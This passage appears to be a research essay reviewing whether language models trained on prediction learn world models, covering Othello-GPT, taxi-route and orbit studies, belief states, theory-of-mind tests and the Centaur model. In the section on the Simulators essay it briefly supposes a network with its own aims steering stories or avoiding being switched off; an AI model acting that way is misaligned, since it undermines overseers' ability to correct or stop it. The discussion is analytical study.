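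The obvious test is to give a model longer numbers than it was trained on. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) describes a small transformer trained on every two-digit sum. Those sums include all 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so the network had seen every step that a longer sum requires, but it still failed on three-digit sums. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) found that improving a model's internal representation of numbers did not stop its accuracy from collapsing on longer numbers.

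Large models have trouble with long sums too. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), leading models of 2025 had to add random numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it then usually wrote a short Python program to do the sum.

Falling accuracy on long numbers doesn't by itself prove that a model lacks a procedure. Someone who adds column by column and gets 99.9% of the columns right will make a mistake in about one in ten 100-digit sums. Where the mistakes occur is better evidence, because random slips should be about equally common in every column, whereas the one-column rule fails only next to a column that adds up to 9. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) makes a similar point about masked diffusion models, which can fill in an answer's digits in any order. A rule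 that uses only a few neighbouring columns looks reliable on ordinary sums but fails when a carry must pass through many columns.

A model may also have a general procedure but not always use it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that one formula described how accuracy on sums fell with length for two models but not for Gemini Pro, perhaps because Gemini Pro used different methods for different lengths. When the prompt made Gemini Pro split the numbers into digits and write out every step, the formula described its errors too.

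Changing the notation is another way to test whether a model has learned a general method or only shallow rules. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites experiments in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers when the two numbers were swapped. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024), Llama-2-7B learned to add in base 9, where 400 comes immediately after 388. In one of its errors, it seemed to treat these numbers as 12 apart, as they are in base 10.

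A model that fails in this way may have the right method but be unable to parse the new notation. Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right when they were written as Python code but only 65% when they were written as word problems, although Naganna and colleagues found that the same core neurons did the calculation in both formats.

The same kind of test works for text. It matters more there because people often consult a model about unusual cases. Queloz and Beckmann give the example of a doctor who asks a model about a puzzling patient. A score of 95% on earlier diagnoses helps only if those patients were similar to this one in the ways that matter. Which ways matter depends on the causes of the disease, which the doctor is trying to find out.

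A model can also use shallow and deeper routes at the same time. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one route through the network goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut goes directly from Dallas to Austin. Both favour the right answer, so we can't tell from the answer alone whether the route through Texas contributed. If we replaced Dallas with a small Texan town that rarely appears in the same text as Austin, the shortcut would no longer help. Rules that still gave the right capital for every such town would have to contain, in some form, information about which towns are in the same state.

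## What a world model is, and whether predictors learn one

Some researchers would say that a network has a world model if it contains information about which towns are in the same state. Others would want evidence that the network uses this information, or that it would apply it to questions outside its training. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes the term as still loosely defined and adopts a broad definition that includes any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. Almost any good predictor would meet this definition, so the disagreement is about which test a network should have to pass.

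### Three definitions and one board game

Researchers have run three kinds of test using the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The written record of a game lists only the squares played. A network that reads this list never receives the board, even though the arrangement of discs on it determines which moves are legal.

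| Definition | Test in Othello |
|---|---|
| Readable state | A probe can read the board from the network's activity, and editing the board there changes the predicted moves |
| Consistent behaviour | The network allows the same continuations after any two openings that lead to the same board, and different ones after openings that lead to different boards |
| Inductive bias | After a little training on a new question about the board, the network gives the same answer for every opening that leads to the same board |

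A network can satisfy one definition of a world model and fail another. An enormous table of openings and their legal continuations would behave consistently, but it would contain no representation of the board to edit. A network might also represent the board perfectly and use that representation to find legal moves, but rely on the last few moves instead when it learns a new task, such as identifying which colour has more discs.

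### Reading and editing the board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was represented by one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and the model was not given the rules. On new games, its most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation can't explain this, because a copy trained without any games that start with one particular opening move out of the four possible, which removes a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

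They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A powerful probe might compute the board itself, since even an untrained network's activity contains traces of the moves. To check for this, they trained the same probes on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums, were wrong on at least 20% of squares in Othello-GPT and about 27% in the untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7% of squares in Othello-GPT's best layer, but on about 26% in the untrained network. Training had therefore made the board much easier to recover from Othello-GPT's activity.

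To find out whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They left the list of moves unchanged and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions had an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missing ones. If the network had still predicted moves for the original board, the average would have been 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board could not occur in any legal game, and the average was 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in the training games, so the network must have a fairly general way of computing the legal moves from a board.

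*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes using those categories read up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for probes using black and white. Adding one fixed pattern to the network's activity was then enough to change a disc's colour, and the predicted moves matched the new board about as well as in the earlier experiment.

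Othello-GPT seems to combine an internal board with some partial rules. Nanda and colleagues compared the layers at which the full board and the list of legal moves first became correct. From about the middle of a game, the moves were increasingly often correct at an earlier layer than the board. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough. Yet editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, with an average of 0.11 errors.

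In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report that all seven learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways. So training on prediction alone can produce a world model by the readable-state definition, at least for a small world with fixed rules and millions of example games.

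### Good directions from a bad map

A common test of consistent behaviour checks whether a model's predicted next move is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this test can be, using a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 rows high, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7 predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because a column is legal until it is full. Two boards can also differ in ways that don't affect the legal moves until hundreds of turns later, so a test of the next move can miss the difference.

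The researchers therefore compared longer continuations, counting one as accepted if the model gave every step a probability above 1%. Their compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are legal after one but not the other.

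They applied these tests to transformers that had learned to predict taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The map had 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
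|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both tests. The model trained on shortest routes did very badly on them, even though it found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. In the detour test, when the researchers replaced 10% of its chosen turns with other legal turns, it almost never reached its destination.

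Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Even the routes from the random-walk model, which did best, required streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. Occasional mistakes do not explain this, because when the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

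The test is somewhat unfair to the two models trained on shortest routes. Most legal turns are never part of a shortest route to a given destination, so even a perfect predictor of those routes would give those turns almost no probability. It would fail the distinction test because its training data lacked them. This problem doesn't apply to the random-walk model. That model separated different places almost perfectly, but half the time it treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. A probe could read the location from the model's activity 99% of the time, but irrelevant traces of the route probably affected its predictions too.

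Part of the problem was too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* trained a model on the same random walks six times instead of once, because its performance had not levelled off after one pass. Its compression score was 0.65, and it completed 85% of routes when detours replaced 75% of its turns, compared with 74% in the original study. Adding a second objective, in which the network also predicts its own next internal state, raised the compression score to 0.71 and the completion rate to 95%.

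*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states of networks trained on small artificial road maps. On one type of map, when different routes led to the same place with the same destination ahead, the network's internal states had an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical. Training the network to predict four steps ahead raised this to 0.44. But predicting further ahead can also make a model treat unconnected places as connected. A simple model that learned the routes A–C–E and B–D–E began to treat A–D as a road when it also had to predict two steps ahead, because C and D both lead to E.

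Othello-GPT passed Vafa and colleagues' tests when it had learned from random games. A version trained on championship games usually failed to recognise when two openings led to the same board. It also failed immediately when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. Yet Li and colleagues' probes had read about 90% of squares correctly in that version. Random games and random walks both produced more consistent models than purposeful play or travel did. But the random datasets were also far larger, so these comparisons can't separate the effects of variety and quantity.

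### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law of gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses planetary orbits to test inductive bias. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that planets move in ellipses and could predict their positions very accurately. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The paper tests whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

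They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an R-squared above 0.9999. R-squared is the share of variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.

Next they trained the network a little further to output the force on each planet. For our solar system they gave it 1% of the true forces as examples, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. For one sample of solar systems, the program produced a formula in which the force was proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times one of the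 masses. Five samples gave five different formulas, and three of them did not include the distance at all. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

One part of this test required knowing the planets' masses, which the orbits hardly reveal. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but its path around a much heavier sun does not. The simulations left out the pull between planets, so even a perfect predictor of positions could ignore their masses. Errors in how the formulas treat a planet's mass are therefore excusable, but leaving out the distance is not, because anyone can calculate it from the positions.

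Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples and checked how the networks labelled other games. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer that had already learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for giving the same label to openings that lead to the same board, and one without that earlier training scored 0.71. For separating different boards, they scored 0.62 and 0.84 respectively, so learning to predict moves had not helped on either measure.

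Other experiments in the study suggest that the networks instead tended to group together boards that allow the same next moves. When the researchers trained the networks to output the whole board, they often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

This is consistent with the evidence that Othello-GPT has an editable board. A network can represent the board alongside the order of moves, the legal moves and much else. A probe finds the board because researchers train it to do so. When the network is trained further on a new task, it may use any of the other information instead, particularly if it sees only a few examples.

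### Kepler, Newton and the format of the data

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit study had made the geometry unnecessarily hard to learn. The study had divided each axis into 7,000 narrow bins and used a separate token for each. At the start of training, the internal codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for bins at opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

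It had only partly succeeded. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to recover positions from the trained network's token codes, they got an R-squared of about 0.86. In the recovered positions, a circular orbit looked like four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate the distance to the sun, which it needs to calculate the force. The researchers acknowledge that the network might have stored the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

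They measured the effect of the bins in simpler experiments with waves. Doubling the number of bins multiplied the shortfall from a perfect R-squared by about 2.5, while doubling the training data divided it by about 2.2. A network with twice as many bins therefore needs more than twice the data to learn an equally good map.

Using plain coordinates instead of tokens solves this problem but creates another. When the network predicts a long stretch of an orbit from its own earlier predictions, small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, which taught the network to handle slightly wrong inputs. With this change, coordinates gave better predictions than tokens.

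What the network learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R-squared of about 0.998, and the forces less well, at about 0.9. With only two positions, the probes read the forces better, at 0.999, than the dimensions, at about 0.9.

A standard approximation shows why two positions favour forces:

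next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, but a network given only two has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which follows from the force.

The reply is a good explanation of how the original network might have failed, but it doesn't show that the new networks would pass the same test. Liu and colleagues used probes to look for forces. They did not edit the forces inside the networks, or train the networks on a few examples to see whether they would extend them according to Newton's law. Their simulations were also simpler, with only one planet and a sun whose mass never changed. Their evidence is therefore about whether forces can be read from a network's internal state, not about the inductive bias that Vafa and colleagues tested.

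Even so, the two studies together are a serious problem for the claim that prediction alone is enough. The networks with long contexts, which had learned ellipses, predicted more accurately than the networks that had learned forces. Choosing the network with the lowest loss would therefore have meant choosing Kepler's ellipses over Newton's forces. The network learned Newton's forces only after the researchers restricted what it could use, and they chose that restriction because they already knew what Newton's law looks like.

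An ellipse is still much more than a shallow rule, because the network has to infer the orbit's size and shape without being given either. For a single planet the ellipse is exactly right, so learning about forces would not have improved the network's predictions on these data. If the planets had pulled noticeably on one another, their orbits would not have been perfect ellipses, and learning about forces could have made the predictions more accurate.

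### Belief states inside transformers

In the planet and taxi studies, the network could work out the current state from what it had read. When the state remains uncertain, the best a predictor can do is keep a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the text so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues looked for belief states in small transformers trained only to predict the next token (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

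One process had three hidden states and produced the letters A, B and C. A belief state for this process is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where the possible belief states form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers describing the network's final activity to the correct point in the triangle, and the mapped points formed the same fractal, which emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief state went with which text, all the points collapsed into the centre, so the fractal was not just a product of the fitting.

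Another of their experiments tested whether a network keeps information that it will need only later. The process repeats a pattern of two random bits followed by a third, which is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. If a reader knows where the pattern starts and has just seen the first bit, that bit doesn't help them predict the second, but they will need it to predict the third.

Shai and colleagues found that the network did keep such distinctions. Distances between its internal states matched distances between the correct belief states with an R-squared of 0.95, but matched differences in next-token probabilities with an R-squared of only 0.31. The information was spread across several layers, and the final layer did not contain all of it.

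This is strong evidence that belief states can be read from a network after ordinary next-token training, although the study did not edit them to see whether predictions changed. The process also had only 36 possible belief states, while the taxi data has about 21 million states, counting each combination of current intersection and destination separately. A network could easily learn the small process completely and the taxi system only in part.

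### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* defines a world model behaviourally, as an approximation of the probability that an action in one state leads to another state. Its proof assumes that the world has a finite number of states and rules that never change. It also assumes that the agent can observe every state, always has at least two possible actions, and can get from any state to any other.

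The agent must also be able to achieve goals that consist of up to *n* steps in order, such as reaching one place and then another. It need not be perfect, but its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If an action leads to some state with true probability P, an observer can then estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

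For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 for goals of 10 steps and 0.075 for goals of 100 steps. The observer gets the estimate by offering the agent choices between two mutually exclusive goals. One goal might be for an action to succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to succeed more than 30 times. A capable agent will pursue the more likely goal. By changing the number 30 and noting where the agent switches goals, the observer learns roughly how often the action succeeds.

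The guarantee doesn't hold for agents that optimise only the immediate result of their next action. The paper proves that such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Next-token predictors also predict only one step ahead, but this result doesn't show that they can do without a world model. The agent only has to choose an action, while a language model's loss depends on the exact probabilities it gives, so the model can't do well without getting them right.

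The theorem is more relevant to language models that post-training has turned into agents, but it unrealistically assumes that they can observe the whole state of the world. The paper also does not claim that agents use such a model to plan.

### Models trained on ordinary text

Games, routes and orbits have exact states that researchers can check. The state of the world in the middle of a web page is much harder to specify, so researchers have usually tested models trained on ordinary text for particular pieces of knowledge. Liu and colleagues cite *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, in which projecting a model's internal codes onto a suitable plane reveals a map of the world. Li and colleagues cite similar work in which a language model's codes for colours matched the standard three-dimensional arrangement of colours.

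Maps like these show that text contains a surprising amount of geography and that prediction can extract it, but they meet only part of the readable-state definition. Nearby towns tend to appear in similar texts, which could be enough to place their codes close together even if the model doesn't use their positions. The maps also show only fixed locations, whereas a world model in the theorem about agents describes how the world changes.

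*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested six open language models on sequences of 20,000 letters. The sequences came from 40 artificial processes, most of them newly invented, with hidden states that change. The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the correct belief states from the models' activity, with a peak R-squared between 0.83 and 0.99.

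The researchers also edited the belief states. Writing the correct one into a model's activity left its predictions about as good as before, but writing in an unrelated one made them much worse. So models that learned from ordinary text can build a usable internal state for a process they have never encountered. They don't make full use of it, though. One of the best models typically predicted only as well as a rule based on the last three to five letters, although its activity contained enough information to do better.

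*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a test that uses text closer to ordinary language than strings of letters are. A hidden variable with eight possible values influences the text, and a model trained on that text formed a noisier version of the belief state that a perfect observer would have. The researchers chose the variable and made it influence the text throughout, so the result does not yet show that models track whatever matters in a real document.

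Tests of consistent behaviour are less encouraging. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave language models seating puzzles with three people and three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fully determined the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further clues were allowed, and its compression score was only 0.21. GPT-4 is several generations old and had been through post-training, so this result is weak evidence about current models or the effects of prediction alone.

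The clearest recent evidence on inductive bias comes from *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026). Detkov and Thomson built artificial worlds of 1,024 states in which actions obey simple laws, such as that moving right always undoes moving left. They showed networks 95% of the moves and tested them on the rest, all of which followed from the laws and the moves they had seen. For example, if moving left from state 2 leads to state 1, moving right from state 1 must lead back to state 2.

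Networks that learned to predict the next state fitted the training moves but did no better than chance on unseen moves, except in a trivial world where two actions were identical. The researchers then hid the intermediate states, so that the networks had to predict the result of two actions in a row. Accuracy on the unseen moves rose to an average of 96% for three kinds of law, including this one. Both methods failed on a fourth kind, in which repeating an action several times leads back to the starting state.

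They found the same contrast in base language models with up to 4 billion parameters, which they trained further on family relationships among people with invented names. After training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", the models identified grandparents correctly only about 1% of the time. Sentences that left out the person in between, like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", raised this to 73%. Some of the improvement may have come from a shortcut, because "parent's parent" is just another way of writing "grandparent". When Detkov and Thomson removed such shortcuts from one of their artificial worlds, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%, still far above chance. Neither kind of sentence taught the models that if Ines is Dana's parent, then Dana is Ines's child.

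## Whether language models represent the people behind the text

Researchers can check a network's internal representation of a game board against the real board, but nobody has a similar record of what the author of a web page believed or wanted. This makes the claim that predictors model people harder to test than the claim that they model boards and orbits, and one claim could be true without the other.

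"Modelling people" can also mean several things. A model might infer facts about the writer, such as their opinions or expertise. It might track what the people in a text believe, as in the example of Ann's keys. Or it might arrive at its predictions by a process like human thought. People can also have one of these abilities without another. For example, a shopkeeper may know what a regular customer will buy without choosing groceries the way the customer does.

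### Inferring a writer's beliefs and aims

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses a simple account of writing in which a writer has beliefs about the world and desires about how it should be, forms an intention to communicate something, and produces text to carry it out. A language model receives only the text, but the writer's beliefs and aims affect the whole document, so knowing about them helps to predict the rest of it. For example, a text might begin "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue it plausibly, a model has to predict what else a person with this unusual belief would think.

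Andreas claims that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the writer and of other people in the text. He also claims that these representations influence what the model writes next, which a probe alone can't establish.

Andreas's first evidence comes from an artificial encyclopedia in which each article has a single author, drawn from three equally common kinds. The first kind believes everything on one list of statements, the second believes everything on another, and the third believes both lists, even where they contradict each other. Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles without author labels. A linear probe of the network's activity at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy.

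If each statement is one token and the lists are equally long and don't overlap, this score is close to the best possible. An author who believes both lists will open with five statements from the same list one time in 16, and that opening can't be distinguished from one by an author who believes only that list. Such articles make up about 2% of the total. When Andreas started the network in the average state for one kind of author, 89% of the time it wrote as that kind of author would.

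Andreas also discusses a 2017 experiment on real text by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever. They trained a recurrent network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One of its 4,096 units indicated whether a review was positive or negative, with 92% accuracy on film reviews. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. Both of Andreas's claims hold here, but only for a very simple fact about the writer, which words like "terrible" often reveal.

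Evidence about more complex aims is less direct. One test uses questions that are often answered incorrectly on the internet. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", it answered 58% truthfully, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories, less than 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the model must have had some correct answers that it did not give with the ordinary prompt. Andreas takes this as evidence that the model represents a writer's desire to be truthful. A learned association between academic language and accurate statements might have the same effect.

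Experiments on beliefs are also hard to interpret when the beliefs are true. Andreas cites probes that read from a model's activity whether a beaker in a set of laboratory instructions was empty. An experimenter's beliefs about a beaker usually match its contents, so such a probe can't show whether the model represents the belief or the contents. Andreas also gives an example in which a belief is false. In a scenario where a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber, GPT-3 wrote that Pat, a physicist, expects them to fall at the same rate, but that a Pat who has never seen the demonstration expects the ball to land first. That version of GPT-3 had been through post-training, so the example doesn't show that prediction alone taught it to distinguish the two Pats' beliefs.

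### One network, many characters

*Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by a researcher writing as janus, argues that beliefs and goals belong to the characters in a base model's text rather than to the network. It calls the network a "simulator" and the characters "simulacra", and compares the network to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but a failing grade reflects the student's knowledge, and another student may pass under the same laws.

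According to the essay, a predictor can produce characters with any goals and any level of competence up to its own limit. It can write both a hero and the villain trying to kill her, and it will write either of them failing if the story seems to be heading that way. A better predictor doesn't necessarily write cleverer characters, because predicting a foolish person accurately means predicting foolish remarks.

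The essay rejects the idea that the network is like an actor who wants to play every part well. An actor who cared about accurate prediction would have a reason to steer a story towards a predictable ending, or to avoid being switched off. Pretraining gives a network no such incentive, because the text it has to predict already exists and its predictions never change it.

Andreas would agree that a base model has no single set of beliefs. The two accounts differ in what they predict:

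| Possible finding | What Andreas's account implies | What *Simulators* implies |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a variable inside the network changes the writer's apparent beliefs | Expected | Compatible, but not required |
| The network has aims of its own that persist across characters | No prediction | Evidence against the view |
| Measured ability varies greatly with the prompt | Expected where the prompt suggests a different writer | Expected for any change of scene or character |
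| The network predicts text that has no human author, such as automatic weather logs | No prediction | Expected, by the same means as characters |

The essay notes that a few pages of text leave most of the process that produced them undetermined, and suggests that the network fills in details only as it needs them. It doesn't claim that the network reruns a writer's mind in detail, though the word "simulator" may give that impression.

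Its reason for expecting no persistent aims also applies only to pretraining. Reinforcement learning scores text that the model wrote, so it can reward the model for steering towards particular results. The behaviour of post-trained assistants is therefore poor evidence for or against the view.

### What characters believe

Psychologists have tested children's understanding of false beliefs since the 1980s, often with stories like the one about Ann and Ben. In another version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is in the bag.

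Michal Kosinski tested 11 language models for "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. According to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), Kosinski drew the controversial conclusion that either models had spontaneously acquired theory of mind or the classic tests don't measure it.

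In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Tomer Ullman made small changes to the tests that remove the person's false belief. If the bag is transparent, for example, the person can see the popcorn and has no reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tests but still treated the person as mistaken in the altered versions.

One explanation is that the models took the shortcut mentioned earlier and presumed that the character would be mistaken. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories in small steps to find out what went wrong. Their results suggest that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is inside. If so, the models failed partly because they lacked knowledge about containers rather than about minds.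 The two are hard to separate, because working out what people believe usually requires working out what they can see.

Later models do much better on the standard tests. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports that the stronger commercial models score at or sometimes above the average human level. But published tests and their answers may be in the training data, and these models have all had post-training, so their scores can't show how much of the ability comes from prediction.

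*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) provides better evidence because it follows two open model families, Pythia and Olmo 2, through pretraining. Every model did best when the character had the same information as the reader. The largest Pythia model, with 12 billion parameters, roughly matched the 13-billion-parameter Olmo 2 on stories where the character knows the truth, but not on stories where the character is mistaken. Even Olmo 2 ended the main stage of pretraining only slightly above chance on stories with a mistaken character when the cue to what the character knew was implicit.

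This fits the earlier point that tracking objects is enough to predict most everyday text, so training rewards it more often than tracking beliefs. Much larger base models may do better, but companies rarely release them.

### Predicting choices in psychology experiments

Centaur, a model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments, is a more direct test. Binz, Akata and colleagues, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), built it from Llama 3.1 70B by adding trainable parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. They trained these on transcripts of 160 experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. A typical transcript describes two slot machines, then records which one the participant played each time and what it paid. Only the participants' choices counted towards the loss.

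Centaur had an average loss of 0.44 nats per choice on participants whose data it had not seen, which corresponds to giving the participant's actual choice a typical probability of about 64%. Llama without the extra training had a loss of 0.58 (about 56%), and psychologists' specialised models had a loss of 0.56 (about 57%). Centaur also did best on an experiment with a new cover story, in which magic carpets replaced the spaceships in its training data.

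Predicting people's choices well doesn't show that Centaur makes choices the way people do. Suppose someone plays the left machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and plays the right one 45 times. A rule that always predicts the previous choice is wrong only once in 99 predictions. But if the same rule is used to play the game, it never switches machines, even after one stops paying.

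In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) had Centaur play a game like this. One machine paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and then only 20%, while the other did the reverse. Centaur was better than Llama at predicting the choices of a simulated learner, but when it played the game itself, it adapted less well to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The Llama model in this comparison had been through post-training, so Centaur's extra training may not be the only cause of the difference.

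In a second game, the researchers found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur's scores and exploration in the same game were close to people's, so the evidence on how Centaur itself plays is conflicting.

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage in predicting people's choices to patterns in the order of those choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) tested this on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best. Centaur still did better than the psychologists' models on all four when the instructions were removed, and on two when everything except the list of choices was removed.

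The same study replaced the instructions with an order to always choose J, and Centaur still predicted what participants had actually done. The study treats this as a failure to understand instructions, but a good predictor should ignore such an order once the record shows that the participant is choosing other letters. The result with only the list of choices is more damaging, because psychologists' models are meant to explain how people respond to rewards and evidence, and that list contains neither. Beating those models therefore doesn't require an account of how people respond to rewards and evidence. Centaur still predicted best with the full text, so it does use information about the task.

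Some of Centaur's behaviour is also plainly unlike a person's. Critics told O'Grady (2025), a reporter for *Science*, that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and give superhuman reaction times. The reaction times are only numbers that Centaur writes, but a good model of people should not give times that are impossible for a person.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) apply to Centaur the earlier point that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They gave other language models a description of one of the experiments, without training them on it, and these models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is on the way to a "model of behavior sans cognition".

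Such a model can still contain useful information about people. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had an automated system invent theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings each. For 25 rounds, the system tested its theories only on choices made by Centaur. The researchers then compared the theories with real people's choices in ten other experiments. The best theory's predictions of the share of people choosing each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points (a mean squared error of 0.021). The two standard theories the system started from were off by about 33 and 40 points.

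Each choice in these experiments was independent of the previous ones, so patterns in their order can't explain the result. The task resembled one in Centaur's training data, though, and the researchers recommend switching to human participants when an experiment is less like those it was trained on. Centaur had evidently learned something true about how people weigh ratings, whether or not it weighs them the same way.

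### Better predictors that read less like people

Studies of reading compare models with people word by word. Researchers record how long people spend on each word, often by tracking their eyes, and calculate the word's surprisal, which is a model's loss on that word. They then test how much surprisal improves predictions of reading time after accounting for factors such as word length and frequency. If a model's predictions resemble a reader's, people should slow down at words where the model's loss is high.

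Some weaker language models match human reading times better than the models that predict text best. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found this in several families of base models, so post-training can't be the cause. The larger models underestimated how long people spend on names.

Larger language models' better memory would explain why their predictions match human reading times less well. An obscure chemist's full name may have appeared hundreds of times in a large model's training data, so the model gives the surname a high probability after the first name. Most readers have never heard of the chemist and slow down at the surname. The high probability is appropriate because the model's task is to predict what the writer wrote, and the writer knew the name. A model with a reader's more limited memory would match reading times better but have a higher loss on the text.

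This supports Yudkowsky's suggestion that models that predict human text very well may not think the way people do. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the results of human thought, so the limits of human memory and attention matter only where they affect what people write. A model that learned to predict exactly where readers slow down would not have to slow down there itself.

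## How a model's size and computation limit what it can learn

Language models have different limits from human memory. Their parameters can store only so much, and they can take only a fixed number of steps of computation before predicting the next token. Either limit could keep a network from modelling the world. But the argument that predicting text requires such modelling depends on these limits, because a network without them could predict from an enormous lookup table instead.

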